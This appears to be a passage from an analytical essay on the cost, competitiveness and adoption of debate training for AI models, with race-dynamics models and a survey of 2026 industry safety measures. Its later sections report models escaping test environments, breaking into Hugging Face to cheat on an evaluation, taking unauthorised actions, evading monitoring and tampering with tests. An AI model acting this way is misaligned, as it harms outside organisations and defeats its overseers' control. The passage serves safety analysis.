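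Accuracy also affects running costs, because a less accurate model needs extra computing to match a more accurate one, which is how Leike measures the performance tax. On the mathematics problems, the model trained by RLAIF would have needed extra computing to match the one trained by debate, and the debate-trained model would have needed some to match the one trained on true answers.

### Running the critic on some queries

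A developer may still want a critic to check certain answers, such as a change to a bank's payment software. Kenton and colleagues suggest sometimes running the full debate after deployment to catch undesirable behaviour. They recommend training the model by debate first, because models that already had bad aims could cooperate to fool the judge.

If one model has learned both roles, the developer only has to give it the critic's prompt to get a critique. Elasky and colleagues found that the first critique provides nearly all the benefit, so the following example includes only one.

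The prices and answer length are illustrative. In the example, the critic gets as many tokens as the answer, to cover the critic's private reasoning. Each of the judge's eight assessments is about 3,000 words, or 4,000 tokens, the length that Kenton and colleagues recorded early in their RLAIF run.

| | Tokens written | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 4,000 | $10 | 4.0 cents |
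| Critique | 4,000 | $10 | 4.0 cents |
| Eight assessments by a smaller judge | 32,000 | $1 | 3.2 cents |
| Total | 40,000 | | 11.2 cents |

A checked answer costs 2.8 times as much as an unchecked one. Using one assessment instead of eight would reduce that to 2.1 times, but the verdict would be less reliable.

If the developer checks a share s of all queries, the average cost per query is

(1 + 1.8s) × the cost of an answer alone

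Checking 1% of queries therefore adds 1.8% to the bill. The increase is larger if the important queries, which are the ones checked, are also longer. If each costs ten times as much as an ordinary query, they make up about 9% of the original bill, and checking them adds about 17%.

Rejected answers add to the cost. If the judge rejects a quarter of the answers and the model tries again each time, the model needs 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 attempts on average, which raises the cost of an accepted answer to about 15 cents. Some rejections will be mistakes, since a critic trained this way rarely concedes that an answer is right.

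Customers would also wait longer, because the critic cannot start until the answer is finished, and the judge cannot start until the critique is finished. A developer could instead send the answer immediately and check it afterwards. That would help reveal patterns of bad behaviour but would not stop a bad answer from reaching the customer.

Checking long agent tasks may be relatively cheap because the critic has to read the work but not repeat it. If an agent writes a million tokens for $10, and reading costs a fifth as much per token as writing, the critic can read everything for $2. The judge reads it eight times at 20 cents each, and writing the critique and assessments costs a few cents more, so the check adds about 37% to the cost of the task. It would add much more if the critic had to rerun the agent's experiments.

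A developer could spend the same money on generating several answers instead of a critique. Kenton and colleagues note that Huang and others found in 2024 that debate between models improved reasoning no more than a majority vote over the same number of responses. Voting is a strong alternative for questions with short answers, but it cannot easily combine three different drafts of a contract.

### Training that continues after release

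Keeping only the generator's first answer saves money, but the generator then no longer faces an opponent and may behave differently, especially on kinds of questions it did not meet in training. To prevent this, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute propose continuing to train the model by debate for as long as it is in use. Their paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

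The model is used for research inside an AI company rather than in a consumer product. One copy of the model answers researchers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Buhl and colleagues expect this to replace one or two weeks of human work.

The developer would run a debate on every answer and action, for instance on whether it was the right next step. Every k steps, the developer would use the results to update the model, with the same reward system as in the original training.

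The interval k matters because a model that has started to go wrong can continue until the next update. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can lose, compared with what an aligned system would have achieved, and T the number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss would grow at most in proportion to

ρk√T

If the number of decisions quadruples, this bound doubles, so the bound on average loss per decision halves. The developer can also halve the bound by updating the model twice as often.

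Debate can leave the model wrong in a share ε of cases, which adds a term proportional to ρεT to the bound. More frequent updates do not reduce this term, so Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes cannot do serious damage.

They do not estimate how much computing this would take. If each answer a user receives also serves as a training sample for the generator, a rough guess based on the earlier threefold estimate is that the system uses about three times as much computing for writing as it would to answer alone. The verdicts and the updates take additional computing.

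Debating each action could cost far more, because an action may be a single short command. An agent that takes 2,000 actions of 300 tokens each writes 600,000 tokens. If the critique of each action takes 2,000 tokens, including the critic's private reasoning, the critiques total 4 million tokens, nearly seven times what the agent wrote.

To check the final paper more strictly, the developer would train another version of the model to check it and would use the paper only if it survived all of n separate debates. Suppose a false paper has a 20% chance of surviving one debate and a sound paper has a 95% chance. If errors were independent across debates, a false paper would survive five debates 0.03% of the time and a sound paper 77% of the time. The developer would then discard nearly a quarter of the sound papers and waste the computing used to produce them. In practice, the errors would probably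 not be independent, because the same judge would tend to make the same mistakes.

Continued training would also require people to keep comparing the judge's verdicts with real human ones as the questions changed, because the judge in this scheme is a model that simulates human judgement. Buhl and colleagues want the company to monitor conversations with the question-answering copy and to have an effective way of updating every copy of the model. They suggest regular outside checks that the company is following the procedure. Updates may make the model more capable, which could let it do harm in ways that the original assessment did not cover.

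Cursor's example shows that frequent updates are feasible, but Cursor gets free feedback from its customers. A company using debate would have to pay for every critique and verdict.

### What a billion users change

If an average answer costs a tenth of a cent and each user asks five questions a day, a company with a billion users spends about $1.8 billion a year on answers, and a company with a million users spends about $1.8 million. The table uses the earlier figure of $98 million for Grok 4 as the cost of debate training.

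| Extra cost | A million users | A billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Debate training, once per model | $98 million | $98 million |
| Answers 5% longer, per year | $91,000 | $91 million |
| Critique and verdict on 1% of queries, per year | $33,000 | $33 million |
| Critique and verdict on every query, per year | $3.3 million | $3.3 billion |
| Continued debate training on every answer, writing only, per year | $3.7 million | $3.7 billion |

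Debate training costs the larger company about 10 cents per user and the smaller one $98 per user. The smaller company would probably train a smaller model, or build on a model that someone else had already trained by debate.

The larger company has more reason to worry about costs that grow with use. If debate made its answers 5% longer, the extra length would cost nearly as much each year as the debate training did. The company would want to measure answer length during a trial run, since measuring it costs almost nothing. It could afford to check 1% of queries, but continued training on every answer would roughly triple what it spends on writing answers.

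The value of each answer also matters. At the prices in the earlier example, 4 million tokens of critique cost $40, which is very little for research that would take a person one or two weeks. So the same company might pay for continued debate training on its internal research agents but not on a free chatbot.

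## Would a company that adopted debate alone fall behind?

A company that can afford debate training may still decide against it, because customers compare its models with those of its rivals. The pessimistic argument is that rivals using cheaper methods can spend the savings on larger models or longer training, so the company that uses debate loses some or all of its lead. It can then drop debate to catch up, or keep debate and lose customers and revenue until its methods no longer affect the models that most people use. Either way, nobody trains the most capable models by debate.

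The argument depends on how rivals respond, on whether the delay is long enough to matter, and on the assumption that debate does not improve the product.

### Cutting safety to win a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

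A team scores 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team scores 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams choose their safety levels before anyone knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But a disaster also becomes more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

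se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at s = 0.8, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.008 from a better chance of winning and loses 0.005 from a higher risk of disaster. Both therefore keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is one half. That chance rises to two thirds if the teams know their own capabilities, whether or not they also know each other's. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with no lead takes no precautions.

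A company that adopts debate alone resembles a team that fixes its safety level at s = 1 whatever the other does. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out this case, but it follows from their assumptions. If the rival stays at s = 0.5, the careful team wins only one time in eight. But a rival that knows about the commitment can stay ahead while cutting safety less, and its best choice is about s = 0.82. The careful team then wins a third of the time. Compared with both teams racing, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, and the careful team's expected score rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

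So restraint by one team can be worthwhile, but only if the rival knows about it and relaxes in response. A rival would have difficulty knowing that a company had adopted debate, because debate takes place inside the company's training runs and the resulting product looks like any other.

In this model, every gain in safety costs an equal amount of competitiveness. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, made the size of the trade-off adjustable. Each company divides its computing between performance and safety, and its chance of winning is its share of the total performance. If X_p is the computing spent on performance and X_s the computing spent on safety, then

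performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance. A and B are constants, and α and β determine how quickly extra computing stops helping. θ is the important number, and it measures the safety tax. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a company whose odds of avoiding disaster are 4 to 1 doubles its computing for both purposes. Its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 80% to 74% if θ is 2, but rises to 87% if θ is −0.5. Jensen and colleagues expect θ to be low or negative where only safe systems sell, as with self-driving cars.

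They also found that a large enough subsidy to one company makes disaster very unlikely, because the company can win the race and still pay for safety. A small subsidy can raise the risk of disaster by making the race closer. A company far ahead of its rivals could likewise pay for debate and still win.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants in a simplified race repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Falling behind seemed to push them towards unsafe choices. The experimenters also expected the level of risk to affect the choices, but the data did not support this. The result for falling behind fits the claim that a company would drop debate once it started to lose, although participants in a game have much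 less at stake than a company's directors.

### How many months does debate cost?

Suppose debate multiplies the total cost of training by R. If the computing available for a training run grows by a factor of g each year, a company can afford the same model t months later, when g^(t/12) = R. Therefore

months lost = 12 ln(R) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts g at 5 for the leading language models. At that value, a cost ratio of 1.2 would mean a delay of 1.4 months, and a ratio of 2 would mean 5.2 months. If g were 4.5, the delays would be 1.5 and 5.5 months.

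If debate multiplies the cost of training every new model by the same factor, a company that adopts it alone stays the same number of months behind its competitors.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies competing for a commercial prize. In this model, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. If all three companies are level, each has a 33% chance of winning.

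The table combines this with the earlier estimates that half of training compute goes to reinforcement learning and that debate triples that amount. The fourth column uses Epoch AI's capability index, on which the best models have been gaining 14 points a year.

| Share of reinforcement learning run as debate | Cost ratio | Months lost | Index points lost | Chance of winning against two level rivals |
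|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 31% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 28% |
| 100% | 2.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 25% |

The last column is only an illustration. Gan chose the value of a head start so that the companies in the model would put half their computing into research, and did not estimate it from market data.

The leading companies have very little lead to lose. In *AI*, a newsletter post from late November, Parekh (2026) gives Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. On the leaderboard's chess-style scale, a 22-point advantage means winning about 53% of votes.

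The leads over other competitors are longer. Epoch AI found that the best openly available models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A leading company that lost 1.4 months would be behind its closest rival but still ahead of the open models. If it lost 5.2 months, it would probably also be behind the open models, which customers can download for free.

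Under Hubinger's test, a training method is competitive if a company that used it would keep any of its lead. Full debate fails this test today, and limited debate is borderline, because the leading companies are ahead of the open models but not clearly ahead of each other.

The formula treats computing power as the only thing that holds a company back. A company could try to avoid the delay by buying more of it. Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost an estimated $490 million to train, and Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so a comparable run in late 2026 might cost about $2.6 billion. A cost ratio of 1.2 would add about $520 million. Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion a year at its current pace, so the extra $520 million would equal two to three days of revenue. But the extra computing power might not be available immediately, since the largest data centres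 take about two years to build.

If growth in training compute slowed, the delays would get longer. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. At that value of g, a cost ratio of 2 would mean a delay of nine months instead of five.

The formula also omits the time engineers need to get debate working and any training time that more chips cannot shorten. If a company spends three months learning to balance the generator and the critic, and cannot do this alongside its other work, those months add to the delay from computing.

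A fixed delay may also matter more as AI systems begin to speed up AI research. In Gan's scenario, capability rises from 0 to 1 over 18 months but doesn't reach 0.5 until about month 15. When the leader reaches 1, a company 1.4 months behind on the same path has about 69% of the leader's capability, and one 5.2 months behind has only a third.

However, customers may not care about a delay of a month or two. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that many businesses facing rising costs found they did not need the most advanced models for most tasks, and moved some work to cheap Chinese ones. Such customers would care more about a price rise than a short delay, which is another reason to watch the length of a debate-trained model's answers.

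### Why companies might adopt debate unasked

So far, debate has only been an expense. The optimistic argument is that it also makes a better product. If a model has learned to please an AI judge, customers get code that passes the tests but is hard to maintain, or reports that read well but contain mistakes. If debate prevents this, a company that uses it will win customers, and its rivals will copy it to win them back.

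RLHF spread in much this way. People preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, which was trained with RLHF, to GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger, so the training was worth more to users than the extra size. RLHF came out of alignment research, but *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post, points out that all the major AI companies now use it, including some that seem to care little about alignment.

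The post also quotes Anthropic's researchers, who reported in 2022 that RLHF made large models more capable, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. This suggests the tax can turn negative as models grow. A company that tested debate only on small models might therefore reject it too early.

The post argues that researchers should look for more methods like this, ideally ones that improve capability so much that anyone building advanced AI would have to use them. Many alignment researchers seem open to the idea. In a survey of more than 100 of them, about 65% disagreed that alignment research and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive.

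One commenter on the post objected that RLHF trains models both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Only the helpfulness training clearly improves the product, and users often complain about the refusals. If a company told its annotators to reward helpfulness alone, the model would probably become more useful still, so the safety training has a positive tax, which the gains from helpfulness training hide. This has some support from Mint's report that some users balked at the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable 5 model when it came out in June 2026.

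Debate mostly avoids this problem because it adds no refusals of its own. It changes how accurately the judge rewards whatever the developer wants. The developer could use it to train a model to sell more insurance or to refuse dangerous requests.

Another commenter objected that a method can improve capability and still be a tax, if the same money would have improved capability more elsewhere. This objection is harder to answer for debate. Debate gained two percentage points over the RLAIF baseline on the mathematics problems, but no published experiment shows how many points a company could have gained by spending the extra computing on a larger model.

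The table gives a rough break-even point. A company that limits debate to a fifth of its reinforcement learning loses 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, so to avoid falling behind, it needs debate to improve the model by the equivalent of 1.6 points. That is a fifth of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about eight points. Full debate would need to deliver three quarters of that gap. Limited debate might make up for its loss, but full debate probably would not, judging by a gain that closed less than half the gap to training on true answers.

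The comparison with RLHF also makes debate look more attractive than it is. RLHF improved on text predictors that often failed to follow instructions, and anyone could see the difference after a few minutes' use. It also added only around 1% to computing costs. Debate has to improve on models that already follow instructions well, and reinforcement learning now accounts for a large share of computing costs. Customers also would not see debate's main advantage in the mathematics experiment, which was that accuracy did not fall late in training.

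Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends measuring trade-offs between safety and performance in conditions as close as possible to real use. For debate, a company would train a model on the fuzzy tasks it sells models to do, then compare the results with those of its existing method. It could do this privately, and a clear gain would encourage adoption more than any theoretical argument.

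*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) advises safety researchers to avoid improving general capabilities, since more capable models can bring dangers sooner. It recommends reporting capability gains alongside safety gains, so that readers can tell whether the total risk has fallen. By that standard, the capability gain that would make companies adopt debate is also a reason to check that debate improves safety by more than it speeds up development.

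### Who gets the benefits?

The two arguments reach different conclusions partly because they are based on different benefits. The company's customers pay for more reliable answers. The company also saves computing if it no longer trains past the point where the model starts to get worse, and saves the time of the experts who would have watched for that point. It therefore has a commercial reason to pay for these benefits.

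A lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, including the company's rivals. Kenton and colleagues consider this kind of benefit the main reason for debate. They give the example of a coding agent that finds it can raise its reward by altering the tests it is supposed to pass. If training rewards such tricks often enough, the model may learn to act in general as if the ends justify the means. A critic that exposes the tricks could prevent this.

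The same critic therefore provides both kinds of benefit, which supports the optimistic argument. Neither customers nor anyone else wants an agent that tampers with tests. But a company that counts only its own benefits will stop paying once its customers are satisfied, and a model may satisfy them and still have dangerous tendencies that they rarely encounter.

Gan's model gives a sense of how large the difference could be. In the main scenario, three companies racing at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys the value of all three. Each is responsible for a third of the hazard, which is a measure of danger that adds up across companies:

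total hazard = −ln(1 − 0.75) = 1.39, or 0.46 per company

In the model, a company that falls 5.2 months behind loses about 13% of its expected value, almost entirely because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. To offset this, debate would have to lower the total hazard by 0.14, which is 30% of the hazard from the company's own models. For a delay of 1.4 months, a reduction of about 8% would be enough.

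If all three companies accepted the 5.2-month delay together, none would fall behind the others. Each would lose only about 1.3% of its value, because it would receive that value later, and debate would be worthwhile if it made their models at least 1% less dangerous. So in a wide range of cases, debate is worthwhile for the companies as a group but not for any one of them alone. These calculations leave out any improvement in the product, and any safety research that the companies complete during the delay.

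A company acting alone would also gain only limited protection. Even if debate made its own models perfectly safe, the other two companies would still leave a 60% chance of catastrophe. Gan reaches a similar conclusion about slowing down. If one company cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if all three did so.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful that self-interest can restrain firms. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop their technology while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without government intervention.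 At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Restraint works here because each firm can see what the other is doing and respond. It is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable models for a while before release. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about capabilities made the race in their model more dangerous. Teams in that model, however, choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns it has a close rival can cut its own safety but can't reward the rival for holding back.

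A company can see how capable a rival's models are more easily than whether the rival trains them by debate. A company that accepted a month's delay to use debate could announce it, but its rivals would have little way of checking. Even a company willing to use debate if its rivals did might therefore assume that they were not using it.

### Debate only where answers cannot be checked

No company has a commercial reason to run all its reinforcement learning as debate, because training on true answers works better where they exist. A company would realistically use RLVR for tasks where a program can check the result, and debate for some or all of the other tasks.

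This puts a company in the upper rows of the table. It loses about a month, and needs only a modest improvement on fuzzy tasks to make up for the lost time. The pessimistic argument is much weaker here than for full debate. Rivals also have to train on those fuzzy tasks, and if they use a simple AI judge, they risk the problems that debate is meant to prevent.

But a company that adopts debate only in part would follow its own interests, so everyone else may miss some of the benefit. The agent that altered its tests was working on a task with an automatic check, and under RLVR alone, nothing would have opposed it. A company could add debates on a sample of such tasks, with a critic that looks for cheating. If this raised the share of reinforcement learning run as debate from 20% to 30%, the delay would grow from 1.4 months to about 2.0. The added debates would improve safety more than sales,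 so a company in a close race would be tempted to skip them and save the 0.6 months.

The division may also shift if companies sell more open-ended work, such as research or managing long projects. Fuzzy tasks would then take up more of their training, and the cost of using debate for them would move towards the lower rows. The commercial benefit should grow as well, since a simple judge is easiest to fool on these tasks.

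### Cheaper ways to do the same job

Debate also has to compete with cheaper ways of improving the reward on fuzzy tasks. A company might start with rubrics, the weighted lists of criteria described earlier. If experts spent ten minutes writing a rubric for each of 100,000 tasks, at $200 an hour, the total would be about $3.3 million, less than 1% of the $520 million estimated above for debate. The experts could finish before training began, without delaying it, and the company could reuse each rubric for every answer the model writes to that task.

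A rubric's weakness is that it stays the same while the model learns. A criterion such as "cites evidence for each claim" rewards relevant and irrelevant citations equally unless the judge checks them. A critic can object to an irrelevant citation even though no one foresaw it. Developers could also combine the two methods by having the critic argue that an answer fails a particular criterion, which would give the judge a narrower question to settle.

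A stronger judge is another option, and it may be cheaper than adding a reply to each debate. In the mathematics experiment, replacing the handicapped judge with the standard one helped accuracy about as much as adding a reply did. The reply is a third turn that the model must also learn to write, whereas the standard judge differs from the handicapped one only in being free to reason and write at length.

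A company should look at how fast a judge gets worse during training, as well as how good it is at the start. When the handicapped judge had a reply to read, its verdicts got worse at about the same rate as the standard judge's did with only a critique, though they started from a lower level. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more than the starting level. If so, a judge that starts out excellent but has no critic may only postpone the problem. A company training the world's most capable model also cannot buy a more capable judge, although it can give an existing one more time to think.

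Companies that already use RLHF could instead keep updating the reward model during training. Collecting 10,000 new comparisons on each of 50 occasions, at three minutes per comparison and $50 an hour, would take annotators 25,000 hours and cost $1.25 million. Annotators would quickly have caught the RLAIF generator impersonating the judge, since anyone reading its answers could see it. They would have been much less likely to catch the false assumption about letter 9 in the typing puzzle, which takes careful thought to notice.

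That difference is the best argument for debate over these substitutes. Rubrics and updated reward models depend on people noticing the model's mistakes, and people will notice fewer of them as models take on harder work. In debate, a critic that improves along with the generator searches for the mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debate is therefore more likely than updated reward models to keep working as models become more capable. Their experiments did not test this prediction, because they included neither an updated reward model nor a rubric.

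For now, a company in a close race has good reason to try the cheap methods first. They cost a few million dollars, cause little delay, and may capture much of the improvement that customers would pay for. Debate becomes commercially attractive only once those methods stop working, and on fuzzy tasks a company may be slow to notice when that happens. If it has no experience with debate by then, it will have to learn how to train a generator and a critic together while its rivals carry on, and will lose months that the formula does not include.

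## What have AI companies done so far?

Google DeepMind has some experience training a generator and a critic together, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also worked on debate. The companies describe this work in research papers and blog posts, but they publish much less about how they train the models they sell. The best evidence on whether one of them would adopt debate without the others therefore comes from other safety measures that required time or money.

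### Who has worked on debate

Dario Amodei, one of the three researchers who proposed debate at OpenAI, is now the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival company. OpenAI later studied related ideas, including the prover-verifier game. In 2024 it also trained CriticGPT, a model that helps human graders find bugs in ChatGPT's code, and said it was starting to build such models into its RLHF work. This was not debate training, because CriticGPT did not compete with the model it criticised.

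At Anthropic, early attempts at debate failed because the models ignored their opponents' arguments and lost track of the discussion over several rounds. Radhakrishnan explains in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* that the debaters in the Claude 2 experiment therefore never saw each other's arguments. The experiment was part of a research plan that Anthropic drew up with New York University. Unlike the 2018 proposal, the plan has the judge consider the whole exchange instead of one disputed point, and learn to judge during training. The judge may also leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete case, so that a debater cannot win by making a question too complicated to settle.

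Radhakrishnan thought the results were promising enough for Anthropic to continue, and wanted to try human judges, as well as debaters that were already scheming against their overseers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael, whom Radhakrishnan thanks for their help, published their own debate-training experiment the following year.

Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team ran the mathematics experiment. Kenton and colleagues plan to continue this work, especially on fuzzy tasks and on ways to stop the critic from fooling the judge. They expect companies to use today's models to grade the next generation during training, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

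Independent groups such as Arcadia Alignment have mostly worked with prompted models or small ones. These groups can cheaply discover that a debate format fails, as the Qwen experimenters did at about $250 a run, but only a company that trains a leading model can adopt debate in that model's training.

Three leading companies have studied debate, but this evidence doesn't show whether any of them has used it to train a released model. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues don't mention any use of debate in Google's products. Google may have decided against it, may still be considering it, or may be using it without disclosing it.

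A company could also use debate and describe it only in general terms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists changes to how the company trains its most capable models, including better reward models for detecting unsafe behaviour and work to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in graders. A trained critic would fit that description, but so would a longer rubric or more human labels.

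Google DeepMind published enough detail about its experiment, down to the word limits on critiques, for a rival to try the method. This is weak evidence that the company didn't think debate gave it a decisive commercial advantage, because it would probably have kept those details secret if it had.

### Paying to keep reasoning readable

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a monitoring program can read this text for signs that a model is about to cheat. To keep the reasoning informative, a developer may have to give up a training method that raises scores but makes the reasoning terse or misleading, or choose a slightly weaker model whose reasoning is easier to follow. Researchers call this sacrifice a monitorability tax. As with debate, customers rarely notice the benefit.

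OpenAI has accepted at least some of this tax. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company measures monitorability during training and again before release. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Neither source reports how much performance OpenAI lost as a result.

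In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which performed better than earlier models but was also better at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI at first restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, but it did not withhold the model over the loss of monitorability.

By the end of November OpenAI was proposing industry-wide rules that would require developers to show that their safeguards worked before their models passed agreed levels of capability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wanted the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but it did not set a pass mark. OpenAI may be more willing to accept the tax if its rivals have to accept it too. Several new incidents over the autumn may also have made it more worried.

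Debate could raise or lower this tax. The judge in the mathematics experiment never saw the private reasoning, so training didn't directly reward the generator for making that reasoning look good. If a developer let the critic read the reasoning, the critic would probably find more mistakes, but training would then reward the generator for hiding mistakes in its reasoning too.

Reading the reasoning also takes computing power. In OpenAI's new system, detectors that need little computing power check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate text and actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.

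That makes monitoring a closer comparison to debate than a pause is, because OpenAI pays for it in every run. Suppose reinforcement learning takes half of a company's training compute, and writing samples takes 60% of that half. Monitoring all the writing then adds

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 6%

to the compute for training. On the same assumptions, running a fifth of the reinforcement learning as debate would add 16%, or 20% at the threefold multiplier behind the earlier estimates of delay. OpenAI therefore took on a continuing cost about a third as large as that of limited debate, and did so without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. If the computing available for training grows fivefold a year, a 6% increase in cost delays a company by about 13 days, and a 20% increase by about six weeks.

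Anthropic soon took on the cost of monitoring too. By the start of September it had built a system similar to OpenAI's that blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Both companies' models had just broken into other organisations' computers, so each company had its own reasons to pay for monitoring.

### Training pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or delayed training several times in the second half of 2026.

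| Company | Measure | What prompted it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Break-in at Hugging Face, and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Paused training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model reached the internet from a closed environment on September 20 | Late September to October 1 |
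| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | Waits before using a new leading model to improve later ones | No incident, according to Amodei | 14 days per model |

The first pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI at first stopped running its leading models on any research task that let them execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. When it announced the two-week pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it was using smaller runs to test its safeguards. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that research, other training and products continued.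 It said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figures.

OpenAI's rivals responded in different ways. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. About two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one of the incidents that led to the pause, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

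Anthropic may not have been following OpenAI, though it looks that way. It was responding to its own incidents, and public accounts do not make clear whether its pause began before or after OpenAI's announcement. Nolan suggests that the two companies were competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

OpenAI's second pause came after an internal research model found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline and used it to ask an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them,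 and running them with tools. It abandoned the training run that had produced the escaped model and planned a new run.

OpenAI restarted training on October 1 with no connection to the live internet. Its models instead browse an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI also used a vast amount of computing to have AI agents attack its training environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some limited internet access.

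Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, a few days before OpenAI announced this pause. The release doesn't show whether Anthropic was training anything during the pause, but it gave customers who were waiting for OpenAI's next model a new alternative. OpenAI then lengthened its delay on September 28 by halting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

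### A delay with no incident behind it

Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is harder to explain as a reaction to events. Its chief executive set out new limits on the company's development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic would start pretraining the model in January instead of November, and use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

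Six weeks, or 1.4 months, is also the delay estimated earlier for a company that runs a fifth of its reinforcement learning as debate. Anthropic seems to have accepted a longer delay earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Those four months fall between the estimates for running half of reinforcement learning as debate and running all of it. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". So at least one leading company has been willing to accept a delay about as long as debate might cause, although it was ahead of its competitors at the time.

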